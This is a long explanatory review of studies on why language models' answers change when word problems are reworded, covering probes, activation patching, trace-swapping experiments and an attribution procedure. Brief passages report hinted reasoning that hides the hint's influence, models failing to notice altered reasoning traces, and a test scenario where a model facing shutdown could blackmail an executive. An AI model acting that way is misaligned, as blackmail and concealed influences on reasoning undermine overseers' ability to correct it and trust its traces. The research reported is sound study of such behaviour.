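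Han and colleagues examined the position of the answer, and they acknowledge that the wording may take effect earlier in the reasoning. Their results therefore can't distinguish a misreading of the question from a mistake in working out the answer.

### Lost information or misread information

A model might get a reworded question wrong because its internal state lacks information it needs, or because the information is there but later layers use it incorrectly. Yu (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Vernier* by replacing the names in cause-and-effect questions with placeholders.

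In one question, a husband sets the alarm with probability 77%. It rings with probability 76% if he does and 26% if he doesn't. The question asks whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. The answer is no, because it rings with probability 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645. In the placeholder version, "husband" becomes X2 and "alarm" becomes X3. This keeps the calculation but removes the familiar story, so it changes the question more than a paraphrase does.

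Yu trained a small set of added weights on both versions together, leaving the model's own weights fixed. With the original as A and the placeholder version as B, the training minimised

−log p_A(correct) − log p_B(correct) + ½ KL(p_A‖p_B) + ½ KL(p_B‖p_A).

The first two terms reward the right answer on each version. The other terms penalise differences between the two sets of answer probabilities, where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B, the penalty would be about 0.27; if the probabilities matched, it would be zero.

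Training could close the accuracy gap under either explanation, but Yu expected the side effects to differ. If the placeholder version lacked necessary information, training would have to rely on a shortcut, memorise answer patterns, suppress information about the story, or make the model worse on the originals. If the placeholder version contained the information but the model misread it, training should raise accuracy on the placeholders without lowering it on the originals, and make the story easier to recover from the model's state.

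The table shows results on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about causes. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe trained to identify the original names from the original questions, then tested on the placeholder versions.

| Model | Original accuracy | Placeholder accuracy | Probe accuracy on placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% → 86.8% | 54.5% → 89.3% | 48.0% → 69.5% |
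| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% → 95.5% | 58.0% → 95.0% | 59.0% → 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.5% → 97.0% | 58.5% → 96.5% | 58.5% → 70.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 58.5% → 55.0% | 54.0% → 55.0% | 61.5% → 65.5% |

For the Qwen models, this matches the prediction for misread information. The improvement came from training on both versions. Qwen2.5-7B's gap widened from 8.0 points to 9.5 when Yu trained it on the originals alone, but shrank to 1.0 with training on both versions, even without the penalty for disagreement.

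However, there may have been little gap to close, since Yu reports that on larger samples the original gaps were too small to distinguish from zero. Before training, the models were also not far above guessing on either version, so training seems mainly to have taught them how to answer this kind of question. On two other benchmarks, where the gaps were large, most of the gap remained. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 34.0 points to 24.8 on CRASS and from 23.0 to 18.8 on e-CARE. Those questions draw on everyday knowledge, so hiding the names may have removed information the model needed.

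The probe's better recovery of the name also doesn't show that the model had kept the information it needed for the answer. The model doesn't need the names to do the calculation, and the probe can use clues that remain in the text. The alarm question, for example, still contains "ringing", "silent" and "set" after the substitution, which makes the missing word easy to guess.

In models without the extra training, Yu also copied the state of the last token before the answer from the original version of a question into the placeholder version. Doing this 80% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B's layers raised accuracy on the placeholder versions from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the 61.5% on the originals. The model's answer then matched its answer to the original version 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the copied state came from an unrelated question. In Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, the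 answers matched at least 98% of the time.

This result is good evidence that the state largely determines the answer at that point, but it would follow from either explanation. If the placeholder version lacked information, copying the original state would supply it, and if later layers processed the placeholder state incorrectly, copying would replace it with one they could process correctly.

No fixed correction worked on CLadder. Yu fitted a general rule for converting the model's states for placeholder wording into its states for the original wording and applied it to new questions, but Qwen2.5-7B's gap grew from 8.0 points to 13.5. More flexible rules also failed to close the gap. However, one such rule reduced the gap from 9.0 points to 1.0 on a set of logic puzzles with renamed objects.

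Several models didn't follow the expected pattern. Phi-3-mini's gap closed mostly because its accuracy on the originals fell. Gemma-2-2B improved on both versions, but the logit lens showed its two sets of intermediate answers moving further apart. Qwen2.5-1.5B still had a gap of 3.5 points, and the names became harder to recover, though the 3-billion-parameter version succeeded. Mistral-7B learned CLadder almost perfectly at the usual learning rate but lost other abilities. At a lower rate, its accuracy barely changed on the originals and rose by only 3.5 points on the placeholders.

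Even if training on both wordings removed the difference between them, that wouldn't prove why the model had failed before. Suppose wording B of the egg problem leads a model to work in dollars first and make more mistakes. Training might teach it to count the eggs first, to calculate more carefully in dollars, or to recognise the type of problem and apply a memorised pattern. Any of these could close the gap, even though the model had never misread the question. Yu concludes only that the placeholders didn't simply erase the relevant content, and accepts that training may have changed how the model makes its decision.

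### Four stages in solving a word problem

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) describe what a model does between reading a problem and answering it. They studied Llama-3.3-70B on problems built from GSM8K templates with varying names and numbers, and they use the egg problem as their example.

| Stage | Result for the eggs | Complete by layer | Main evidence |
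|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | x eggs collected, y and z used, the rest sold at u each | 22 | Accuracy of a probe for words such as "Janet" falls from 78% to 53%, near chance |
| Planning | (x − y − z) × u | 36 | Patching between problems that need different operations |
| Operand binding | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 | Accuracy of a probe for the numbers rises from chance to 77% |
| Computation | 18 | 80 | Accuracy of a probe for the answer rises from chance to 93% |

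The boundaries came from comparing the model's states on different problems at the position just before the answer. At layers 22 and 36, states for problems from different templates became less alike, while states for problems from the same template stayed as similar as before. At layer 40, states for problems from the same template also became less alike, as expected if information about their different numbers had just reached that position. The same sequence appeared in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, at different depths.

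The planning stage has no clear target for a probe, because the same plan can take several forms. Qu and Gomes instead paired problems with the same story and numbers, one of which needed an extra operation. They replaced all the question states in one with those from the other and measured the effect on the log-probability of the correct answer:

effect = (patched − unpatched) / (donor − unpatched).

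An effect of 1 means that the model responds to the patched problem as it would to the one that supplied the states, and 0 means that the patch did nothing. The effect was 1.00 before layer 22, which is almost guaranteed because an early patch amounts to replacing the question. By layer 36 it had fallen to 0.21, so most of the information needed from the patched states had already passed to the rest of the text. When the two problems differed only in their numbers, the effect was still 0.62 at layer 39, then fell to 0.26 at layer 40. The model therefore seems to determine which operations to use before it fills in the numbers.

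The clearest probe results come from problems that the model solved correctly when Qu and Gomes told it to answer without showing any work. It solved 24.1% this way, compared with 95.0% when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers probed the model just before it began its written reasoning, the probes for the numbers and the answer stayed near chance. They conclude that in that case binding and computation happen while the model writes. A model with a long trace may therefore plan and calculate many times, rather than once in a single pass through its layers.

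To study failure, researchers added an irrelevant clause to each problem. When the model reasoned in writing, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.0%. A more neutral clause with the same length and numbers lowered accuracy only to 89.8%. The researchers then copied the model's internal states for the question from the neutral version into the version that had failed. Copying had its full effect up to layer 22 but almost none by layer 36, which places the failure in the planning stage.

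They also looked for the attention heads responsible for these failures. A head is a part of an attention block that determines which earlier tokens to draw information from. In layers 23 to 36, 134 heads pushed the model away from using the irrelevant clause and 163 pushed it toward using it. Doubling the output of the first group corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling random heads elsewhere corrected 19%, which shows how easily a disturbance can change a wrong answer. The difference is good evidence that the heads matter, but their roles aren't simple, because doubling the second group also corrected 33%.

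When the researchers switched off both groups of heads, the model's accuracy fell to 2% on problems it normally solved. Two annotators classified 91% of the new failures they sampled as planning errors, in which the model read the problem correctly but chose the wrong operations or left some out. When the researchers switched off random heads instead, the share of planning errors was 10%.

If the phrase "all but the 3 … and the 4" led a model to plan (y + z) × u, copying the question states from wording A should correct the error before the planning boundary but not after. If the phrase instead made the model confuse the 4 with the $2, copying should keep working until the numbers are in place. Qu and Gomes didn't test these predictions, because the failures they studied came from an irrelevant clause, not a paraphrase. Their method also relies on texts of equal length with matching positions,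 but wording B puts the price before the eggs that Janet keeps, so there is no obvious place to copy each state.

### Distance between internal states

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, kept the wording fixed and varied the capitals and spaces around labels such as "Question:". Three two-way choices gave eight formats, and the distance between two formats was the number of choices on which they differed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the more two formats differed, the further apart the model's internal states at the last prompt token tended to be (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.92). Answers tended to agree less when these states were further apart (correlations of −0.31 to −0.64). The correlation with agreement was usually strongest between layers 10 and 18 of 32.

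Kang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the format makes the model's internal states unstable, which in turn makes its answers inconsistent. But a model's state has to change for it to register capitals at all, and a probe could identify the format with over 99% accuracy. The same correlations could arise if the format affected the answers in some other way. Both ranges also come from the layers with the strongest correlations, so the links look stronger than they would in a typical layer.

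Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat the rest of the model after a given layer as a function of the state h at that layer. For a small change Δh, the change in the log-probability of a chosen next token is roughly the gradient multiplied by Δh. This gives an approximate upper limit:

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖.

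Researchers tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning rose from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient fell, but the product of the gradient and the distance still rose. The researchers argue that language models are sensitive to wording because they push such prompts apart. By contrast, an image classifier they trained tended to bring pictures of the same kind together.

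As the limit rises in later layers, it becomes less informative. The rise doesn't mean that the effect of the wording is growing, because two prompts have only one final difference in log-probability, and the left side of the formula equals that difference whichever layer supplies h. The comparison with image classification is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the image states to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The distance of 70 shows that they did not do the same for the language models. If the states grow longer from layer to layer, the distance between them will increase even when the angle stays the same.

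Their patching experiment is stronger evidence. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability between equivalent prompts was 2.49. Copying a state from one prompt into the other reduced the difference to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway, and 0.73 at three quarters. The states clearly influence the output. The larger effect in later layers is less informative, because patching the last token after the final layer would remove the difference completely.

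Some of the difference may also reflect the form of the response. Liu and Chu measured the token for the correct option letter, but only four of their 12 prompt templates end with "Answer:". After the other eight, the model may begin with a different word, which is the same problem that affects likelihood scoring.

Typing errors usually moved the models' internal states furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, while replacing one to three words with equivalents moved them least. It isn't clear whether synonyms or reordering moved them further, because the paper's main text reports that reordering did, but an appendix reports the opposite for every model and dataset.

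### A late layer and a wrong count

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. A probe could still predict the list's length from the model's state at every layer after the first input step, explaining at least 93% of the variation. The logit lens showed 10 as the top-ranked number just before the MLP block in layer 26 of 28, and 14 just after it. Venkatesh concludes that the model had the correct count and a late layer overwrote it.

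The evidence for a correct count is weaker than it looks. The probe used 13 prompts that differed only in how many times they repeated the word, so it could have succeeded by detecting prompt length. The 10 in the logit lens may not have been a count either, because 10 was also the top-ranked number entering layer 26 when the list had 11 or 12 words.

Layer 26 contributed to the error. In the question about ten apples, replacing the layer's MLP output with an average from other prompts changed the answer from 14 to 11. Setting the output to zero left the answer at 14, though it raised the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong one.

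Venkatesh then tried five wordings of the instruction on the same model.

| Wording | Favourite number before layer 26's MLP | After it | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Three of the four rewordings changed the top-ranked number entering the block, so some of the effect of the wording must have come from earlier layers. The "how many" version had the same top-ranked number as the original but a different answer, so the answer depends on more than that number. In the "tally" version, the logit lens showed 8 at layer 26 but the model answered 10, which shows that the lens's reading can differ from the final answer. With only one prompt for each wording, the experiment can't show how common these patterns are.

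### Conflicting results and missing traces

The studies find signs of a wording effect at very different depths.

| Study | What changed | Measurement | Depth in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Names and number formats | First different token in the logit lens, flipped pairs | 28% to 61%, depending on the model |
| Qu and Gomes | Irrelevant clause | Loss of the patching effect | 28% to 45% in Llama-3.3-70B |
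| Kang and colleagues | Spaces and capitals | Strongest link between distance and agreement | 31% to 56% |
| Yu | Placeholders | Strongest patch before the answer | 80% in the Qwen models |
| Venkatesh | Instruction wording | Change to a wrong number | 93% in Llama-3.2-3B |

These depths measure different things. A difference can appear in the early layers, alter the plan in the middle layers and determine the answer only near the end. The tasks, models and kinds of change also differ, so the table can't show at which layer paraphrases generally change the answer.

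The results for Qwen2.5-7B conflict more directly. Han and colleagues never corrected a flip by patching, but Yu could transfer the original answer 97% of the time. Where they patched probably explains much of the difference. Yu replaced the state from which the model produced a one-token answer, while Han and colleagues replaced states where the two texts differed. The label "entangled" may therefore reflect the choice of patch position as much as the model itself.

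Qu and Gomes found that information about names had largely disappeared by layer 22 at the position they examined, yet Han and colleagues found that changing the names flipped 18% to 27% of answers. Both findings can be true, because a name could influence the plan or the written working before information about it disappears from that position.

Results also differ on whether a patch made for the individual question works better than a general repair. The patch clearly worked better for Yu on causal questions and for Han and colleagues in Llama-3. But in Mistral the two did about equally badly, and in Qwen the best general repair reversed 7% of flips while patching reversed none.

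None of the six studies repeated its internal tests on long reasoning traces. Yu and Liu and Chu measured the next token after the prompt, and Venkatesh asked for a number with no working. Qu and Gomes came closest by letting models reason step by step, but these were not reasoning models. Kang and colleagues included a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs in their behavioural tests. It answered inconsistently across the eight formats on 51% of commonsense questions, compared with 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when told to reason step by step. However, their main internal analysis covered the Llama model at the end of the prompt.

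A long trace gives a model more chances to correct an early misreading, but it also gives a small difference more chances to grow. Long traces also make changes inside the model harder to measure. A 2,000-token trace from a 32-layer model has 64,000 hidden states, one per token at each layer. Once two traces differ by a single word, their later states depend on the differing traces as well as the differing questions, so the distance between those states no longer isolates the effect of the original wording.

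## Experiments that assign a flip to one step

A trace is ordinary text, so an experimenter can move it from one wording to another without measuring anything inside the model. If a model answers 18 on wording A and 14 on wording B, the experimenter can give it wording A followed by the trace from wording B. The new answer indicates whether the 14 travels with the trace or stays with the wording. A swap like this is wasted on a faulty paraphrase or a misread response, so it comes last in a longer procedure:

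1. Check that the two wordings have the same meaning and the same correct answer, before looking at any of the model's answers.
2. Run each wording several times and save every trace and response.
3. Regrade all the saved responses, including the repeats.
4. For each flip that remains, compare the conclusion of each trace with the stated answer.
5. Swap the traces.

Researchers have carried out each of these steps in some form, but on different models and questions. Running all five on one set of paraphrases is a proposal, and the egg examples below are illustrations, not results.

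The last step needs a model that lets the experimenter supply the start of its output. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) had to leave proprietary frontier models out of *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* because those models' interfaces don't allow this.

### Four combinations of wording and trace

With two wordings and two finished traces, there are four combinations. For each one, the experimenter closes the trace with its usual end marker and forces an answer. Three of the possible patterns are:

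| Input | Answer follows the trace | Answer follows the wording | Error needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A, trace A | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Wording A, trace B | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Wording B, trace A | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Wording B, trace B | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If the answer changes with the trace, the difference arose before the answer step. If it changes with the wording while the trace stays fixed, the wording acts directly on the answer step. The error may also require both the wording and the trace.

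The two unswapped combinations should reproduce the original flip. They may not, because a forced answer can differ from the answer a model states in its own response, as Li and colleagues found with misstatements. If they don't, the experimenter should let the model write several full responses after each trace and use the answers from those instead of the forced answers.

### Direct and mediated effects

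Answers are often a matter of probability, so it helps to put numbers on the four combinations. Let F(w, t) be the probability that the model answers correctly when it receives wording w and trace t. Then

total effect = F(B, trace B) − F(A, trace A)

direct effect = F(B, trace A) − F(A, trace A)

mediated effect = F(A, trace B) − F(A, trace A).

The direct effect changes the wording and keeps the trace. The mediated effect changes the trace and keeps the wording. They don't usually add up to the total, because the wording may matter more with one trace than with the other. The missing part is the interaction:

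interaction = F(B, trace B) − F(B, trace A) − F(A, trace B) + F(A, trace A).

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time with wording A and trace A, 90% with wording B and trace A, 30% with wording A and trace B, and 10% with wording B and trace B. The total effect of changing both is −85 points, which is the sum of a direct effect of −5 from changing only the wording, a mediated effect of −65 from changing only the trace, and an interaction of −15. The interaction is the difference between the 5-point drop from changing the wording with trace A and the 20-point drop from changing it with trace B.

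The split also depends on the starting point. Measured from wording B and trace B, the wording accounts for 20 points and the trace for 80, which together exceed the total of 85. Averaging the two starting points gives 12.5 and 72.5, which add up to the total. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of average to divide a change in accuracy between the share of questions that get an answer and the accuracy of those answers. On one science benchmark, asking a model for a direct answer instead of reasoning raised its accuracy by 19.5 points. The share of questions with an answer rose by 21.0 points, while accuracy among the answers rose by 2.5. An average hides the interaction between wording and trace, so a study of rewording should publish all four values.

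Percentages of the total effect can also mislead. If the new trace lowers accuracy by 50 points and the new wording raises it by 10, with no interaction, the total effect is −40 points and the trace accounts for 125% of it. In a statistical analysis of programming problems, *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports shares above 100% that result from opposing effects like these.

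These formulas describe one pair of traces. To learn about the wordings in general, the experimenter has to average F over many traces from each wording.

### Finding the place within the trace

Trace B contains everything the model wrote after reading the question, so moving it moves any misreading, choice of method and arithmetic error together. A trace where the model misreads which eggs are sold and answers 14 will produce the same pattern as one where it adds 3 and 4 to get 6 and answers 20.

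Reading the trace doesn't always show which step went wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined failed first attempts at word problems and found a false equation in only 32.9% of them. The two largest types of failure, misread questions solved correctly and wrong plans carried out correctly, made up 47.5% of the total in the training data. In one trace for an egg problem, the model multiplied the 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never called for, and made no error after that. An automatic checker passed the trace. A person might call this mistake a misreading or a bad plan, and the equations alone don't show which it was.

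A narrower swap moves only the opening of the trace, where reasoning models often restate the task. *ReTrace* (2025), which classifies the parts of traces to visualise them, has a separate category for these restatements. The experimenter places the restatement from trace B after wording A, and the one from trace A after wording B, then lets the model continue many times from each. If the restatement from trace A corrects most of the answers to wording B, the model's own restatement of wording B probably caused the errors.

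The experimenter can then carry over longer and longer prefixes of trace B. Here are invented results for two traces, both moved to wording A:

| Text from trace B | Misread trace: continuations ending at 14 | Adding slip: continuations ending at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Restatement | 64% | 4% |
| Restatement and first calculation | 90% | 70% |
| Whole trace | 98% | 96% |

In the misread trace, most of the shift toward a wrong answer happens when the model restates the question, before it does any arithmetic. The other trace causes no such shift until the model has written 3 + 4 = 6.

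Someone still has to read the sentence where the share jumps, because its position in the trace doesn't show whether the model misread the question. If the trace starts with "I'll work out the money first", the model is choosing a method, not misreading the question. A late jump can still come from a misreading, since the model may misread the question but write nothing about it until the first calculation.

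Letting the model continue also gives it a chance to undo the swap. Wording A is still in its input, and von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recovered from altered traces. If an early prefix has only a small effect, the error may have been harmless, or the model may have corrected it. Forcing an answer straight after the prefix prevents recovery, but models often change such early answers if they keep reasoning. Using both methods at each cut would show how much of the error the model repairs.

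### Trace swaps that researchers have run

The idea predates reasoning models. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treated reasoning as the link between problem and answer, and paired an original problem with the reasoning written for an altered version. Bao, Zhang and colleagues applied causal analysis to instructions, reasoning and answers in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024). They found that models often departed from the ideal chain between the three, and that making a model larger didn't fix this by itself.

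Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, came closest to swapping traces between paraphrases. They swapped traces between translations of the same mathematics problems and had the model answer directly. The model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and they made it reason in each question's language by starting the trace with a phrase in that language. The table shows its accuracy on Chinese and Telugu. The unswapped values are approximate because they come from accuracy drops the paper reports for another test.

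| Language of the question | Chinese trace | Telugu trace |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | about 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Telugu | 0.87 | about 0.28 |

Zhao and colleagues don't calculate direct and mediated effects, but they can be calculated from these figures. Going from Chinese to Telugu lowers accuracy by about 60 points. The direct effect of the question's language is about −1 point, the mediated effect about −48, and the interaction about −11. Nearly all the loss therefore depends on the change in the trace, presumably because the model reasons badly in Telugu.

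The question's language mattered more when the traces were in Swahili. With those traces, the model scored 0.33 on English questions and 0.26 on Swahili ones, a difference of about 17 problems out of 250. Translating Swahili or Telugu traces into English before the swap usually raised accuracy, so a trace's language can matter as well as its content.

Part of the mediated effect may come from the trace's final sentence alone. When Zhao and colleagues changed a number in that sentence in the Chinese traces, the model's accuracy fell by 59 points, and 54% of its answers matched the false number. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 20 points, and only 3% of its answers matched. Swapping traces could therefore measure copying in one model and something closer to reasoning in another.

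In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used hints instead of translations. They added a suggestion to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B, and measured the probability of the suggested option. To measure the hint's direct effect, they added it but kept the trace written without it. To measure the mediated effect, which passes through the trace, they removed the hint but kept the trace written with it. Traces that never mentioned the professor still made the suggested answer more likely in all three smaller models they tested.

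They also tested Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. When the hint appeared in metadata tags, the mediated effect was negative on both sets of questions, meaning that the trace written with the hint in the prompt made the suggested answer less likely. The trace can therefore work against the prompt's direct influence. The two formulas use only three of the four combinations of question and trace, omitting the hinted question with its own trace, so they can't show whether the question and trace interact.

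In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested where in a reasoning trace a hint changes the answer. They chose 40 questions on which a hint made the model give a wrong option at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they took one hinted trace that gave this option without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from the first sentence of the trace, then from the first two, and so on, generating 100 continuations each time. The share of continuations with the suggested answer usually rose gradually, with no single jump. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. Macar and colleagues conclude that a hint nudges many small decisions, including whether to backtrack.

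Some of that rise was inevitable, because each trace ended on the suggested answer and a model usually moves toward a trace's conclusion as it sees more of the trace, however that reasoning was produced. A better comparison would use traces that reached the same wrong option without a hint. Still, the gradual rise is a warning for paraphrase studies, because a search for one faulty step will often fail if a rewording also acts through many small choices.

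Other studies have tested whether answers depend on the reasoning by altering it. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) patched the internal states of the reasoning tokens and compared the damage with that from matched control patches. In some models and tasks, patching the reasoning did almost no more damage than the control patches, even though the reasoning read plausibly. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on it more. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) swapped the reasoning in diffusion language models, which can fill in the parts of a response in any order. Reasoning based on the opposite evidence moved answers 28.3 points further toward its conclusion than the same tokens did in shuffled order.

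None of these experiments swapped traces between two paraphrases in the same language. Hints supply an answer and translation changes every word, so the effect sizes measured with them don't apply to rewording.

### From 60 recorded flips to an attribution table

Suppose an experimenter has 500 pairs of paraphrased word problems and runs each wording five times. The experimenter compares the first run of each wording and finds 60 flips.

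The experimenter checks the pairs and finds 20 in which the rewording changed the correct answer. Dropping these pairs, which include 9 of the 60 flips, leaves 480 pairs and 51 flips. The experimenter then regrades the responses and finds that in 14 of the 51 flips both responses state the same answer, and that the software missed 3 other flips. This leaves 40 flips.

In 4 of the 40 pairs, both traces reach the same conclusion and only the stated answers differ, so those flips belong to the answer step. In another 3, at least one trace has no clear conclusion. In the other 33, the traces reach different conclusions, and the experimenter swaps the traces between the two wordings. After the swap, the answer follows the trace in 26 pairs, follows the wording in 2, and shows a mixed pattern in 5.

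For the 26 pairs where the answer follows the trace, the experimenter then swaps prefixes. In 7 pairs, the answer shifts after an incorrect opening restatement of the problem. In 12, it shifts at a later step, and in the other 7 it shifts gradually.

The table collects these results. Its third column shows the same classification for disagreements between runs of identical text, after regrading and scaled to 480 pairs.

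| Source of the difference | Between wordings | Between repeats | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording changed the correct answer | 9 | – | – |
| Extraction or grading | 14 | – | – |
| Answer step | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Opening restatement | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Later reasoning | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 63 | 24 | 16 |

The total is 63 because it includes the 3 flips the software missed. The excess covers only the 40 pairs in which the stated answers really differ.

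The undetermined row contains the 3 pairs with an unclear trace, the 5 mixed patterns and the 7 gradual shifts. Forcing these into the other rows would make the table less accurate. In real data the row could be much larger. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 incorrect traces from a task with whole-number answers. In 434 (62%), nobody could derive the model's answer from the visible reasoning. Some traces stopped early or contradicted the answer, while others described the work without doing any arithmetic. Some providers also show only a summary of the trace, which could omit the step responsible for the flip.

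### Which flips were due to chance

Subtracting 24 from 40 corrects the total but doesn't identify 24 particular pairs as chance disagreements. Suppose 100 pairs all behave like the earlier egg example, with 90% accuracy on wording A, 60% on wording B, and 9 points of excess disagreement. Every pair has the same probabilities, so the excess can't be assigned to 9 particular pairs.

Repeated runs can show that the wording caused a particular flip only in extreme cases. If a model gives the answer 18 in all 20 runs on wording A and the answer 14 in all 20 runs on wording B, the wording almost certainly caused the flip. If it answers correctly in 18 of 20 runs on A and 12 of 20 on B, more runs will measure the effect more precisely, but they won't show whether one particular wrong answer on B was due to chance.

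A trace swap can't show that rewording caused a flip either, because it can give the same result when the wording hasn't changed. If two runs of wording A end at 18 and 14, swapping their traces will normally swap their answers. When the answer follows the trace, the swap shows only that the answers differed because the traces did.

Without the table's column for repeats, an experimenter would wrongly focus on later reasoning. It is the largest identified source of disagreement between the stated answers, at 12 flips, but repeats of the same text would produce about 10 of these anyway. Opening restatements account for fewer flips but more of the excess over repeats.

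The excess in each row is still uncertain because the counts are small, with 7 flips where 2 were expected. Comparing every run of wording A with every run of wording B, instead of only the first of each, would use the data better.

### Limits of the method and how to control for them

A borrowed trace may be text the model would not have written in response to that wording, and models don't seem to notice this easily. Napa and colleagues replaced or altered the traces of four large reasoning models, then asked the models whether anyone had changed their traces. Even when the whole trace came from another model, their accuracy was often no better than guessing. Without a warning that the trace might have changed, they performed at chance.

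Borrowed text can still influence a model less than text the model generated. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into traces from a simulated office, where a model facing shutdown could blackmail an executive. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces left the nearby reasoning unchanged in 24% to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for sentences the model had generated at that point. These were single insertions, so the result may not apply to complete traces, but it suggests that swapping only a restatement could understate the restatement's effect.

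One control is to transfer a trace to wording A from a third paraphrase on which the model also answers 18. If accuracy falls, the transfer itself does harm. For a restatement, the experimenter can also avoid the transfer by generating openings under wording A until the model itself writes one with the same content as the restatement from trace B.

A trace can also repeat the wording it came from. If trace B begins by quoting "all but the 3 she eats for breakfast", moving it to wording A also moves part of wording B, and a direct effect of the phrase will look like an effect of the reasoning. The experimenter can control for this by replacing the quotation in both traces with the same neutral list of quantities. This edit can itself change the answer, so the experimenter also needs to rerun the unswapped combinations with the edited traces and check that the flip still occurs.

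Garcia found that corrupting the last third of a worked solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with an explicit answer line, but by only 4 points with that line removed. A swap that keeps the line may therefore show only that the model copies the answer. Running the swap both with and without the line separates copying from use of the working. Garcia also recommends testing the question with no reasoning at all. If a model answers 18 from wording A alone, its answer may stay at 18 after a swap because it never depended on the trace.

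Several steps can fail in the same run. The model might misread wording B, reach 14 and then give 7, the number of eggs, as its answer. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) handles a similar problem by assigning each failure to the first stage that breaks. In its tests, a reasoning model has to identify the relevant instructions, decide which ones apply and then act on that decision. This rule gives every failure exactly one cause but does not count later faults. An experimenter could instead record every fault, then repair them separately and together. If the model answers correctly only when both the restatement and the response are repaired, both faults should be recorded.

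The number of flips assigned to each fault also depends on which fault is corrected first. Suppose that in 4 of the 9 flips from faulty paraphrases, the grader also misread a response, and the two stated answers were actually the same. Checking the pairs first assigns 9 flips to faulty paraphrases and 14 to grading, as in the table. Regrading first would assign 5 and 18. The total is 23 either way, and averaging the two orders gives 7 and 16. Listing the 4 overlapping flips in their own row would be clearer, because correcting either fault alone would have removed them.
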